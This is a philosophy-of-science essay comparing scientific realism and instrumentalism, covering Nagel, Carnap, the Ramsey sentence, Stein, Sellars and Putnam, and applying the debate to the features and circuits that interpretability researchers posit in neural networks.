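# Scientific realism and instrumentalism about the internal representations of learned models

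## Theories, trained networks and what is said to be inside them

Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for representing, predicting and controlling phenomena, and that scientists need not believe they are more than that. The dispute is about as old as modern science, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* begins its history with Cardinal Bellarmine and Galileo. Bellarmine took Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful tool for matching what people see in the sky, whereas Galileo held that the planets really orbit the sun.

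A similar dispute now arises about learned models, which are systems, usually neural networks, whose parameters are set by training rather than by a programmer. Researchers describe these networks as containing features, concepts and circuits. One can believe such descriptions are true, as Galileo believed Copernicus's theory was, or treat them only as useful tools, as Bellarmine treated that theory. These positions may also differ less than they seem to, since Stein (1989), in *Yes, but... Some Skeptical Remarks on Realism and Anti-Realism*, argued that the most sophisticated versions of realism and instrumentalism do not contradict each other.

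### Realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers usually divide realism into three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* sets out. The metaphysical claim is that the world scientists investigate exists independently of anyone's mind. The semantic claim is that theories mean what they appear to mean, so "protons have positive charge" is a true or false statement about protons, not an indirect statement about instrument readings. The epistemological claim is that scientists have good reason to believe their best theories, read literally. In this debate, "unobservable" means undetectable by the unaided senses, so planets and platypuses are observable, while proteins and protons are not, even if a microscope can show them.

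Realists restrict the epistemological claim to mature theories, and many of them want a theory to have predicted something new before they believe it. They also claim only that these theories are "approximately true", because they expect most current theories to be wrong somewhere. Closeness to the truth has proved hard to define precisely. Karl Popper tried to define it by comparing the true and false consequences of two theories. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed that, on his definition, a false theory can never be closer to the truth than another theory, so the definition can't rank false theories as it was meant to.

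Instrumentalists agree on less. According to the encyclopedia entry *Instrumentalism*, they all hold that one can make full practical use of a theory either without believing its apparent claims about nature or without taking it to make any. Suppose a physicist sees a white streak in a cloud chamber and reports that an electron went through. The oldest strict form of instrumentalism treats the physicist's theory as a rule for getting from some observations to others, and rules are neither true nor false. *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy* (Psillos 2022) uses the example of Philipp Frank, a physicist and philosopher who wrote in 1932 that a theory is "false" only in the sense in which a blunt knife is a false instrument for cutting. Some logical empiricists held that sentences about electrons could still be true, but changed their meaning, so that "electron" might just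 mean "white streak in a cloud chamber". Few philosophers now defend either proposal. Psillos objects that Frank's version makes causal laws arbitrary. If the theoretical symbols describe nothing, then two incompatible laws that link the same observations are equally good, and there is no fact about which of them describes nature.

Another kind of instrumentalist takes statements about electrons literally and rejects them, holding that electrons do not exist but that it is useful to reason as if they did. Psillos uses the term "denialism" for the claim that a theory's unobservable entities do not exist. Hans Vaihinger gave the classic statement of the "as if" version in 1911 and included atoms among his useful fictions.

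Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is milder and has had more influence since 1980. Van Fraassen also reads the report literally and grants that it is true or false, but sees no need to decide which. He asks that a theory be "empirically adequate", meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. He stays agnostic about the electron. John Dewey, who coined the word "instrumentalism", fits none of these descriptions well, because he thought that the objects of science are real enough in the contexts where scientists use them.

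Realists agree that theories are useful instruments, because a theory that correctly describes hidden causes should help people predict and control their effects. According to Psillos, realists reject only the instrumentalists' further claim that theories are *nothing but* instruments.

### Success, replacement and rivals

Boucher and Forbes (2024), in *The pragmatic turn in the scientific realism debate*, name two arguments that have dominated the last forty years of this debate, one on each side. The realists' no-miracles argument is that the truth, or approximate truth, of scientific theories would explain why their predictions are so accurate, whereas if the theories were badly wrong, that accuracy would be a vast coincidence. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 version, realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Van Fraassen replied that success needs no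 such explanation, since scientists discard the theories that fail, much as natural selection removes ill-adapted organisms. That explains why the surviving theories are generally successful, but perhaps not why a particular one works. Other critics say the argument makes a statistical mistake, because how strongly success indicates truth depends on how common true theories are among all those scientists might have tried, and nobody knows that figure. In the same way, what a positive medical test indicates depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the test will flag those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. John Worrall answers that the no-miracles argument was never a calculation of probabilities.

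The chief argument against realism is the pessimistic induction. Scientists have repeatedly accepted successful theories and later rejected them as false, so, by induction, they will reject today's theories too. For example, astronomers used Ptolemy's system, in which planets move on circles whose centres move on other circles, to compute planetary positions for some fourteen centuries until Copernicus, and none now believes in the circles. Larry Laudan's 1981 paper is the usual reference. Even without an induction over the whole of history, a few successful theories about things that do not exist are enough to weaken the inference from success to truth. Realists mostly respond by narrowing what they defend. They exclude immature theories, or they adopt selective realism, believing only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its success, and then argue that later theories have kept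 these parts. The standing objection to selective realism is that it is too easy to identify the "responsible" parts afterwards, by looking at what survived.

Underdetermination arises when the evidence available at a given time doesn't settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can rule out six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Rival scientific theories may likewise agree about everything observable and differ only about what lies behind it, in which case observation gives no reason to prefer one. Astronomers in Ptolemy's time, for example, could reproduce some planetary motions with either circles on circles or a single off-centre circle that itself moved. Sometimes a new instrument later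 provides evidence that decides between the rivals. Antirealists usually make the stronger claim that there will be rivals whatever evidence comes in, and realists doubt that anyone has shown this. Realists also argue that a better explanation deserves more belief even when the observations fit both theories equally well. Their opponents ask why simplicity or unity, which make an explanation attractive, should be signs of truth.

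Arguments about science as a whole may not be able to settle any particular case. Peter Achinstein drew that lesson from Jean Perrin's 1908 argument that molecules are real. He thought the argument was convincing because of the evidence about molecules. A posit is anything a theory or description takes to exist. If Achinstein is right, the case for or against the posits of network research will depend on what researchers can do with networks.

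### What researchers find in a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation in layers. The input, for instance a film review converted into numbers, enters at the bottom. Each layer typically multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants, the weights, adds up the results, applies some simple further function and hands the outcome to the next layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as

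a⁽⁰⁾ = x,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),

where x is the input, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the calculation in layer l, and the result of the last layer is the output. In a language model the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A training program starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a great many examples, and adjusts all the weights a little at a time to reduce the error.

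A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. If a layer produces two numbers, one can plot its activation as a point on graph paper. A layer in a large model produces thousands of numbers, so its activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A direction in this activation space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. For example, the direction (1, −1) means raising the first number and lowering the second by the same amount.

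Directions matter because single units turned out to be poor places to look for features. Early work on image classifiers suggested that one unit might respond to red and another to vertical edges. As networks grew, researchers began to doubt that units and features matched so neatly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now expect to find features spread over many units, along directions nearly at right angles to one another. This field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the mechanisms by which trained networks produce their outputs. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but reading billions of numbers does not reveal how the network handles a film review, so researchers have built instruments to find out.

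The simplest of these instruments is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the activations. In an invented example, a layer produces two numbers for each of four film reviews, two favourable and two hostile.

| Review | Activation | First number minus second | As a sum of dictionary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | (5, 4) | 1 | 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) |
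| favourable | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) |
| hostile | (4, 5) | −1 | 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) |
| hostile | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) |

Neither number alone separates the favourable reviews from the hostile ones. The first number is 5 or 2 for the favourable reviews and 4 or 1 for the hostile ones, so no cut-off works, and the second number is no better. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first classifies all four reviews correctly, with a positive result meaning "favourable" and a negative one "hostile". For a fifth review with activation (7, 5), the result is 2, so the probe classifies it as "favourable". The probe's success on the four reviews shows that one can read the reviewer's opinion along the direction (1, −1).

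To train the probe, the researcher had to choose the property in advance and label the reviews. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The last column of the table uses a dictionary of three directions, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and writes each review's activation as a sum of two of them. A researcher who notices that (1, 0) appears only with favourable reviews may label it "favourable opinion" and call it a feature. But the probe reads favourable opinion along (1, −1), so even in this toy case two different directions could be given that label. Joshi and colleagues point out that finding a compact way of writing the activations with a sparse autoencoder does not by itself show that it is the only one.

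Neither instrument shows whether the network uses what the researcher has read. To find out, researchers change an internal value, let the remaining layers run as before, and look at the output. They may delete a component (ablation), replace an activation with the one from a different input (patching), or add a multiple of some direction to an activation (steering). Suppose our network goes on to output "recommended" or "not recommended". Subtracting (1, −1) from the activation (5, 4) gives (4, 5). If the output for that review switches to "not recommended", the change along this direction made a difference. If the output stays the same, the opinion may have been readable at this layer even though the later layers compute their answer from something else.

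Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate, yet steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They illustrate the limits of such evidence with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. A researcher whose probe predicts refusals from a layer may conclude that refusal is readable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither finding justifies claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the same effect on new kinds of prompt.

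A circuit is a larger posit, a subset of the network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular computation. In image networks, Chris Olah and colleagues described curve detectors in early layers and detectors for wheels or floppy ears in later ones, with weights connecting them. Researchers usually test this kind of claim by intervention too, removing the circuit and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

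### Posits and representations

The word "feature" has two uses in this literature, often within a single paper. The philosopher's post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. Sometimes a feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout, and sometimes it is the item inside the network that responds to snouts. Philosophers of mind call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and what it stands for the *content*. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In the example of the reviews, the direction (1, −1) is a possible vehicle and the reviewer's favourable opinion is its content.

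Whether the things a researcher posits in describing a network are real is a different question from whether the network's own representations are true of the world, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a researcher reports that a language model encodes each country's capital along certain directions, and that for Australia it encodes Sydney. If the report is correct, the model has a real representation that is false, because the capital is Canberra. Conversely, a probe might read "Canberra" off a layer that plays no part in the model's answers. A researcher who announced that the model stored a fact there would be wrong about the model, even though Canberra is the capital.

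The question about posits covers both vehicles and contents. The claim that a direction encodes favourable opinion is about what goes on in the network, and it can be true even if the network misjudges half the reviews. Here the researcher's description plays the role of the scientific theory, and the network is the piece of the world it describes. What follows is mainly about whether such descriptions are true of the network. Whether the network's representations are true of the world outside it matters only later, when the evidence comes from comparing different models.

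## The argument that realism and instrumentalism come to the same thing

Psillos uses "compatibilism" (here unrelated to free will) for the thesis that realism and instrumentalism do not conflict when stated carefully. Ernest Nagel and Rudolf Carnap defended the thesis in the 1960s. Nagel argued from the logic of inference, and Carnap from the choice of a language for science. Stein revived the thesis in 1989, relying mostly on what physicists have done with their theories.

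### Premises and rules

Nagel made his case in *The Structure of Science* (1961), in a chapter that Balashov and Rosenberg (2002) reprint in their anthology *Philosophy of Science*. He begins by arguing that a theoretical statement is not shorthand for statements about observations. For example, "There is now an electric current in this wire" implies that the needle of a particular meter would move if someone connected that meter to the circuit. But it implies the same about every other meter of that kind, and a current also has thermal, chemical, optical and magnetic effects. Physicists may yet discover new ways of detecting currents, so nobody can complete the list of observation statements that the sentence is supposed to abbreviate.

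This failure is not a problem for instrumentalists who regard a theory as a rule for getting from some observations to others, since a rule doesn't abbreviate anything. On their view, the theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules is a way of representing the gas that lets a physicist calculate, from some measurements, how much heat will warm it by a given number of degrees. Nagel grants that this view has advantages. Physicists use idealised notions, such as perfect elasticity or a perfect vacuum, that do not seem to describe any existing thing. It is hard to say what would make a statement about them true, but a rule that uses them may work very well. Physicists also treat a gas as a swarm of separate particles when they study its heat and as a continuous medium when they study sound. These two theories contradict each other if both are taken to describe the gas, but physicists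 can use them as tools for different purposes without contradiction.

Some instrumentalists hold that theories are rules for drawing conclusions and so cannot be true or false. Nagel thinks they should not call theories fictions, because a fiction is false. The choice of a rule is also not a matter of taste, because a rule works only if events really are related in such a way that its conclusions generally agree with what people later observe.

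But it does not follow that theories cannot be true. Nagel points out that the statement that New York is about 225 miles from Washington is true as well as useful to anyone planning a journey. Physicists test whether neutrinos occur where a theory places them, which suggests that they treat the theory as a set of claims about what is and is not the case.

He argues for compatibilism on the ground that the same general statement can play either role. Psillos illustrates this with someone heating a piece of copper.

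| With a general premise | With a rule of inference |
|---|---|
| This copper is a metal. | This copper is a metal. |
| This copper is getting hotter. | This copper is getting hotter. |
| All metals expand when they get hotter. | |
| Therefore this copper is expanding. | Therefore this copper is expanding. |

In the right-hand column the reasoner goes straight from the two facts about the copper to the conclusion, using the rule "from 'x is a metal' and 'x is getting hotter', infer 'x is expanding'". Philosophers call this a material rule because it applies to a particular subject matter, whereas a formal rule such as "from 'p and q', infer 'p'" applies to any. If some metal shrank on heating, the general premise in the left-hand column would be false, and the rule would be a bad one because it would lead from two truths to a falsehood. For Nagel there is therefore, on the whole, "only a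 verbal difference" between asking whether a theory works well for drawing inferences and asking whether it is true.

Statements about networks can also be used in both ways. In the earlier film review example, "activations with a positive reading along (1, −1) come from favourable reviews" can be used as a premise about the network or as a rule for guessing a reviewer's opinion from an activation.

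Nagel calls the dispute between realists and instrumentalists "a conflict over preferred modes of speech", even though realists seem to believe in atoms and instrumentalists seem not to. He thinks "real" is a vague, honorific word that is best avoided. An instrumentalist who says that atoms exist can mean that the evidence shows atomic theory to be an adequate rule of inference over a large field. A realist says that the evidence supports the theory well enough for us to accept it, tentatively, as true. Nagel thinks these two claims differ only in wording.

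The copper example is the easiest case for Nagel, because anyone can observe the metal, the heating and the expansion. In the theory of gases, the premises are about molecules, while the observations we start from and those we predict are about pressure and heat. Nagel's argument shows that a theory supports the same conclusions about observable things whether it is used as a premise or as a rule of inference. It is less clear that the premise and the rule are therefore the same claim, and Wilfrid Sellars replied that only the truth of a theory could explain why it is a satisfactory rule.

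### Carnap's two statements

Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, sided with Nagel in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966) and called the conflict "essentially linguistic". He wrote that calling a theory a reliable instrument means that its predictions of observable events will come true. He thought this was essentially the same as saying that the theory is true and that its unobservable entities exist. His one condition was that instrumentalists must not add that theories are neither true nor false, or that atoms and electrons do not really exist. That condition excludes Philipp Frank, who compared a false theory to a blunt knife, and Hans Vaihinger, who counted atoms among his useful fictions.

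The claim that the two positions are equivalent can still be questioned. A theory that is reliable in Carnap's sense is what van Fraassen calls empirically adequate, and he holds that such a theory may be false.

The 1974 edition, which Carnap had revised shortly before his death in 1970, no longer contains the equation. He now advises philosophers to stop asking whether theoretical entities are real and to ask instead whether to prefer a language for physics that contains theoretical terms or one without them, which is a practical decision. A new footnote refers to his 1950 paper *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, where he distinguished questions asked inside a language from questions about whether to adopt the language.

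*Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism* (Friedman 2012) explains how Carnap applied this approach to the electromagnetic field. A physicist can sensibly ask whether the field is real. On Carnap's proposal, accepting that it is means adopting a language with a term for the field, say "E", taking Maxwell's equations as postulates about E, and using them with rules connecting E to measurements to predict observations. If a philosopher grants all this and still asks whether the field is *really* real, Carnap calls that a pseudo-question, one that has no content.

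In 1966 Carnap held that realists and instrumentalists say essentially the same thing, but in 1974 he held only that they prefer different languages, and people can have good practical reasons for such a preference. Psillos notes that the second statement is weaker than the first, but Friedman treats the later wording as Carnap's definitive view.

### The Ramsey sentence

Carnap also had a technical reason for thinking that the two sides could agree. He wanted to know how much of a theory is left without its theoretical terms. In 1951 the logician William Craig had shown how to replace a theory with one that has no theoretical terms but exactly the same consequences about observable things. However, the replacement has infinitely many axioms, even when the original is simple. Nelson Goodman, who was not a realist, objected that it therefore does nothing to organise what we know.

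The philosopher Carl Hempel identified a further loss from giving up theoretical concepts. Someone who sees an object attract iron filings can infer, though not with certainty, that it is a magnet, and can then deduce from the theory of magnetism that moving it may produce a current in a nearby wire. Without the concept of a magnet, they would have nothing to connect the filings to the current.

Carnap preferred a method due to Frank Ramsey, which keeps the structure of the theory and removes only the names of its posits. Here is an invented theory of balloons with two posits, charge and field. Every balloon that someone has rubbed carries a charge, everything that carries a charge has a field around it, and everything with a field around it attracts hair. Let Rx stand for "someone has rubbed x", Cx for "x carries a charge", Fx for "x has a field around it" and Hx for "x attracts hair", where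 x is any balloon. The theory is then

∀x [(Rx → Cx) ∧ (Cx → Fx) ∧ (Fx → Hx)],

where ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". To form the Ramsey sentence, one replaces C and F with variables and puts "there are" in front:

∃X ∃Y ∀x [(Rx → Xx) ∧ (Xx → Yx) ∧ (Yx → Hx)].

In words, there are two properties, X and Y, such that every rubbed balloon has X, everything that has X has Y, and everything that has Y attracts hair. The theory no longer contains the words "charge" and "field", but it still implies that a rubbed balloon attracts hair, because the balloon has X and therefore Y.

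Carnap held that the Ramsey sentence of a theory has the same explanatory and predictive power as the theory. If physicists replaced their theories with Ramsey sentences, they would no longer use the word "electron", but they would still assert that something in the world has the properties they now attribute to electrons. They would avoid only the question of what exactly "electron" means.

Hempel objected that the Ramsey sentence avoids hypothetical entities only in letter, since it still asserts that they exist. In a reply published in 1963, Carnap argued that the entities need not be unobservable physical objects, because the variables can range over mathematical ones, such as numbers and classes. For example, the electromagnetic field becomes a function that assigns numbers to points of space and time, where each point is itself a set of four numbers. The Ramsey sentence then amounts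 to the claim that observable events correspond to some mathematical structure in the way the theory requires.

On this reading, Carnap's 1966 equation holds for the balloons. If every rubbed balloon attracts hair, the class of rubbed balloons can serve as both X and Y, so the Ramsey sentence is true. Getting the observations right is therefore enough to make the Ramsey sentence true, though not the original theory. Instrumentalists can accept the Ramsey sentence without believing in charges or fields, and realists can accept it because it follows from the theory they believe. But it may not say everything that realists want to say. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had already objected to a similar idea of Bertrand Russell's, arguing that such claims are too easily true.

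The Ramsey sentence also led Carnap to revise his book. Psillos quotes letters between Carnap and the philosopher Grover Maxwell, who wrote in June 1966 that thinking of theoretical entities in Ramsey's way should not count as instrumentalism. Carnap agreed, and explained that in an early draft he had distinguished a "negativistic" instrumentalism from a neutral one, which he identified with Ramsey's way. He said that after a reader told him people always used "instrumentalism" in the negative sense, he hastily reduced the views to two and mixed things up. The strong statement of 1966 is more plausible if "instrumentalist" means someone neutral about unobservable entities, but many philosophers of the time would not have used the word that way.

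Friedman thinks that Carnap may still have succeeded in staying neutral between realism and instrumentalism. Van Fraassen would have scientists assert that observable events fit into an abstract model, and Carnap gives the Ramsey sentence almost exactly that content. Yet Carnap also hoped that science would yield ever deeper insight into "the structure of the world", and structural realists likewise hold that theories get the world's structure right even where they misdescribe the things in it. Friedman takes how much Carnap shares with both van Fraassen and the structural realists as a sign that his neutrality was real.

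### What theories are instruments for

Stein complains that realists and instrumentalists have never properly identified what they disagree about. He recalls two fallacies that friends heard about in one of Hempel's courses, "nothing but" and "something more". The instrumentalist claims that a theory is nothing but an instrument, and the realist demands something more of it. Stein asks the instrumentalist what the theory is an instrument *for*, and asks the realist what more there is to want.

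Stein thinks that physics students badly underestimate a theory's scope, the range of facts people expect it to get right, when they say, as they sometimes do, that a theory is only an instrument for calculating the results of experiments. He describes a lecture in which the physicist Eugene Wigner said that, according to many people, quantum theory is only used to calculate how particles scatter off one another. Wigner called this almost true, but added that the theory is also used to calculate the density of aluminium. Quantum theory also accounts for the magnetism of iron and the colours of ordinary bodies, and the intended scope of natural science as a whole is everything that happens in nature. Stein's instrumentalist therefore treats a theory as an instrument for *representing* all phenomena, not just for calculating the results of experiments.

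Stein finds even this too narrow, because scientists also use successful theories as clues in the search for better ones. His instrumentalist must count this among the uses of a theory. A researcher who discards a theory's posits once the calculations are done may miss clues to a better theory.

Realists usually answer that they want the theory's terms to refer to real things and its statements to be true. Stein has two objections. First, he asks how anyone could find out whether a theory that represents all the phenomena correctly and adequately is also true or is nevertheless false. He traces this difficulty to Kant, who held that all theoretical knowledge is of the world as we experience it.

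The other objection is that instrumentalists can also accept reference and truth, in a perfectly good sense of those words. The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for a formal language by working in a richer one. His method lets us extend a physical theory with clauses such as "the word 'electron' refers to electrons". For each theorem of the original theory, the extended theory then implies that the theorem is true. The extended theory is itself a theory, so someone who regards all theories as instruments can accept it as another instrument. If the realist insists on *genuine* reference, beyond what the extension provides, Stein replies that this only repeats the demand for something more without explaining it.

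Richard Boyd, a realist, had tried to find a difference between realism and instrumentalism in scientific method. He argued that some fruitful methods of inquiry depend on a realist view of theories, and that only realism explains why these methods succeed. Stein replies that instrumentalists can do whatever realists can. If we can describe the methods and their success by referring only to theories and phenomena, instrumentalists should adopt the methods too, because the record shows that they work. For instance, anybody can follow the advice "when a theory has predicted well, look for further effects where its posits would produce them." If we can't describe them that way, it's unclear what Boyd's evidence is supposed to be.

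Stein admits that this passes quickly over Boyd's main claim, which is about explaining the success rather than achieving it, but he argues that realism cannot explain anything until someone has given it a clear sense. He compares the realist explanation to the claim that grass looks green because it really has the quality we see. We see the grass because it exchanges energy with its surroundings and so sets off processes in our nerves. The quality the claim adds plays no part in those processes, so it explains nothing about our seeing.

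A realist might object that electrons, unlike this extra greenness, help produce a streak in a cloud chamber. Stein would reply that electrons then belong to a scientific theory connected with phenomena, and that his instrumentalist already accepts such theories. This reply depends heavily on how much his instrumentalist accepts, as Psillos and other realists have stressed.

### Gravity and the ether

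Much of Stein's case consists of examples in which a philosophical attitude seems to have helped or hindered a great physicist. Christiaan Huygens, in the seventeenth century, was convinced that every natural effect results from bodies pushing one another, so he explained weight by a very fine matter that swirls around the earth and, because it tends to move outwards, drives ordinary bodies inwards. The swirling had to keep changing direction, or it would have swept ordinary bodies along with it. When Isaac Newton showed that weight decreases with the square of the distance from the earth's centre, Huygens accepted the argument and adjusted the speeds of his swirls to fit. But he never accepted that all bodies attract one another, because he could see no mechanism for it. His demand for a hidden cause led him to reject a better theory in favour of a poor explanation, and Stein finds it extraordinary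 that so clear a thinker did not ask what could make the fine matter move in that way.

Lord Kelvin made a similar mistake two centuries later. Nineteenth-century physicists generally thought that light and electromagnetic forces travelled through the ether, a medium filling all space. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, but Kelvin doubted it because nobody had built a satisfactory mechanical model of the ether. He remained doubtful until his death in 1907.

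Henri Poincaré erred in the opposite direction. He was an instrumentalist who regarded the ether as a fiction. He entertained the idea that charged particles exchange momentum with it, but did not take the idea very seriously, and held that the momentum of the particles had to balance by itself. Physicists have since established that bodies do exchange momentum with the electromagnetic field, which Stein thinks can fairly be called the "ether". He also points out that instrumentalism gave Poincaré no reason to treat particles as more real than the ether, since both were posits of the same theory. Stein calls this a double standard and thinks it is a leftover of realism.

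Stein holds up the physicist Maxwell as an example to follow. Maxwell believed in the ether because energy takes time to travel from one body to another and has to be somewhere in the meantime. Yet he treated his own early, detailed models of the ether as aids to thinking, and later replaced them with the general dynamics of Joseph-Louis Lagrange, which allows laws of motion to be stated for a system without saying what it is made of. Maxwell only partly carried out this programme. Hendrik Lorentz completed it in 1892 from a more instrumentalist motive. He wanted a theory of bodies that move through the ether without dragging it along, and he took Maxwell's views as his foundation because, he wrote, this seemed hard to achieve without some theoretical idea as a guide.

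Later physics supports Maxwell's caution. Physicists could not build a satisfactory mechanical ether, but the general principles of dynamics survived, first in relativity and then in quantum theory. Stein thinks this is typical of changes in fundamental theory, in which the mathematical structure tends to persist better than the list of things the theory is about.

Stein's simplest example is Newton's theory of light. Newton analysed sunlight into "rays", meaning small parts of light, each travelling along its own path. According to later theories, light has no such parts, but Newton's findings about the different kinds of light and how they bend remain correct. We can work out in detail why his notion of a ray served him so well, and Stein finds this more instructive than asking whether the word "ray" referred to anything.

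Stein says the same about atoms and the ether, two favourite examples in the realism debate. Hilary Putnam, writing as a realist, held that the nineteenth-century word "atom" referred to something and that "ether" did not. Larry Laudan argued against realism by citing the ether as a successful posit that doesn't exist. Stein objects to both views because nothing has all the properties that physicists of the time ascribed to atoms, or to the ether, and important parts of both theories were right.

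These cases make a good argument against crude versions of either view, since Huygens and Kelvin went wrong by demanding too much behind the phenomena, and Poincaré by not taking a useful posit seriously enough. They are weaker support for compatibilism, because there are few of them and Stein chose them himself. Two people can also do equally good physics while disagreeing about what exists, so success in research may not show whether their beliefs differ.

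### What each side has to give up

Stein concludes that there is "no difference that makes a difference" between an enlightened realism and a sophisticated instrumentalism. The adjectives matter, because both sides have to change their views before they can agree.

Instrumentalists have to stop denying that unobservable things exist, accept that a theory's scope may include everything in nature, and use the theory as a guide to further research. They also cannot treat electrons as less real than chairs. Stein makes this last point using the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who held that only minds and their perceptions are real but did not deny that there are chairs in the ordinary sense. Stein argues that whatever entitles us to call chairs real also entitles us to call electrons and fields real, and he accepts realism in this sense without reservation.

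On Stein's view, realists can still believe in electrons and ask what a theory implies about how the world is made. But they have to give up the claim that truth and reference add something beyond a correct and adequate representation of phenomena. They should also accept that any science has some principles it cannot explain further, rather than inventing a mechanism beneath them, as Huygens did. Stein concludes, "Realism - Yes, but . . . instrumentalism - Yes also; No only to anti-realism."

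Psillos thinks the instrumentalist has conceded nearly everything in this settlement, and some realists would agree that it is closer to a win for realism than to a compromise. Kyle Stanford, who later developed his own compatibilism, reads Stein's paper more evenly, as an account of how the aims of realism and instrumentalism converge when both positions become more sophisticated.

Mitsch (2019), in *An Examination of Some Aspects of Howard Stein's Work*, argues that this common reading is mistaken and that Stein was rejecting the debate, not reconciling its parties. He takes the "realism" and "instrumentalism" of the famous sentence, both in quotation marks in the original, to be manners of speaking rather than doctrines, and thinks a good scientist can use either. Maxwell, for example, spoke with conviction about what the world is like, while Lorentz spoke with more detachment about the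 forms of current theories but still took them seriously as theories about the world.

Mitsch draws much of his evidence from Stein's 1958 doctoral dissertation, which compares Galileo with Descartes. Both began by wrongly assuming that falling bodies gain equal amounts of speed over equal distances. Galileo noticed and corrected the mistake, but Descartes did not. Stein connects such failures with a craving for final clarity and certainty, since Descartes claimed more than "moral certainty" for his principles. The physicist Ernst Mach made a different mistake when he rejected atoms by a standard of reality that, applied consistently, would have counted about equally against chairs. Stein admired Galileo's combination of reserve and judgment, and Mitsch thinks Stein wanted the same from philosophers.

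Someone with those habits would see little value in the debate as philosophers usually conduct it. If realists claim that theories are true of a world beyond all possible phenomena, no investigation could bear on the claim, so it is irrelevant to science. If they are instead making a historical claim about whether terms such as "ether" referred, it is too crude, because scientists were more confident in some parts of a theory than in others and used different parts in different ways. Mechanical philosophers of the late seventeenth century, for example, largely agreed on general notions such as mass and force, but they disagreed, and were often hesitant, about what underlay them.

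Mitsch's reading fits the dissertation well and explains why Stein spends so little time stating a position of his own. It fits the end of the paper less well, because there Stein accepts both views and rejects anti-realism, and so seems to take a position. The choice of reading matters to anyone who wants to apply Stein's argument outside physics. If Stein reconciled two doctrines, they can try the combined doctrine on another science. On Mitsch's reading, they can borrow only a method, which is to ask what each posit contributes to the theory and how good the evidence for it is.

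## The argument that a difference remains

Wilfrid Sellars, a realist, criticised Nagel's position in 1965. He called it "irenic instrumentalism" because it offered peace between realists and instrumentalists. Nagel had said that asking whether a theory is satisfactory as a rule of inference differs only verbally from asking whether it is true. Sellars asked what makes such a rule satisfactory.

### Why a rule works

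Psillos states the objection in general terms, and the invented theory of balloons can illustrate it. A satisfactory rule leads from truths to truths, here from "someone has rubbed this balloon" to "this balloon attracts hair". If the theory's statements about charges and fields are true, they explain why the rule can't fail. Someone who keeps the rule but thinks those statements are neither true nor false has no such explanation and, according to Psillos, no ground for relying on the rule.

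That last step goes too far, because seeing a thousand rubbed balloons attract hair gives us some reason to expect the next one to do the same. But physicists also use theories to predict kinds of events that nobody has yet seen, and for those there is no record of past cases to rely on.

Psillos has two further objections to Nagel. First, an instrumentalist who treats some statements as premises and others as rules has to say which are which. The obvious way, treating statements about observable things as premises and the rest as rules, requires a sharp line between observation and theory, and Psillos thinks there isn't one. Second, he argues that Nagel's instrumentalist, even when saying that atoms are real, gives them a second-class reality compared with tables and pointer readings.

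### Putnam's uranium

In 1963, Hilary Putnam gave an example of a prediction with no past successes to support it. Atomic theory implies that slamming together two pieces of uranium 235, each too small to explode alone but large enough combined, will cause a nuclear explosion. Without the theory's vocabulary, the prediction is that two particular rocks will explode when someone slams them together, and the evidence is that two rocks have never exploded when people put them together.

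Some illustrative numbers show how much the theory matters. Suppose people have slammed 1,000 pairs of rocks together and none exploded. One simple rule for estimating a chance from a record, due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one to the number of explosions and two to the number of trials. It gives (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2), or about 0.001. Now suppose that a physicist, on the strength of many other experiments, thinks the theory has a 0.9 probability of being true. If it is true, she expects an explosion with probability 0.95. If it is false, she falls back on the record of the rocks. Her probability of an explosion is then

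0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.8551,

which is more than 800 times as high. Her other experiments are observations too, but without the theory they would seem to have nothing to do with exploding rocks.

The calculation needs a probability that the theory is true, which is awkward for anyone who says that theories are neither true nor false. The calculation is just as awkward for someone who is certain that atoms do not exist, because they must replace 0.9 with 0 and 0.1 with 1, which gives 0.001 again.

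However, an instrumentalist can replace "the theory is true" with "everything observable happens as if the theory were true". The second statement is at least as probable as the first, since whatever a true theory implies about observable things is also true. Assigning it a probability of 0.9 gives the same answer, 0.8551. So the example shows that the physicist needs the theory and has to trust what it implies about events nobody has tested, but not that she has to believe in atoms.

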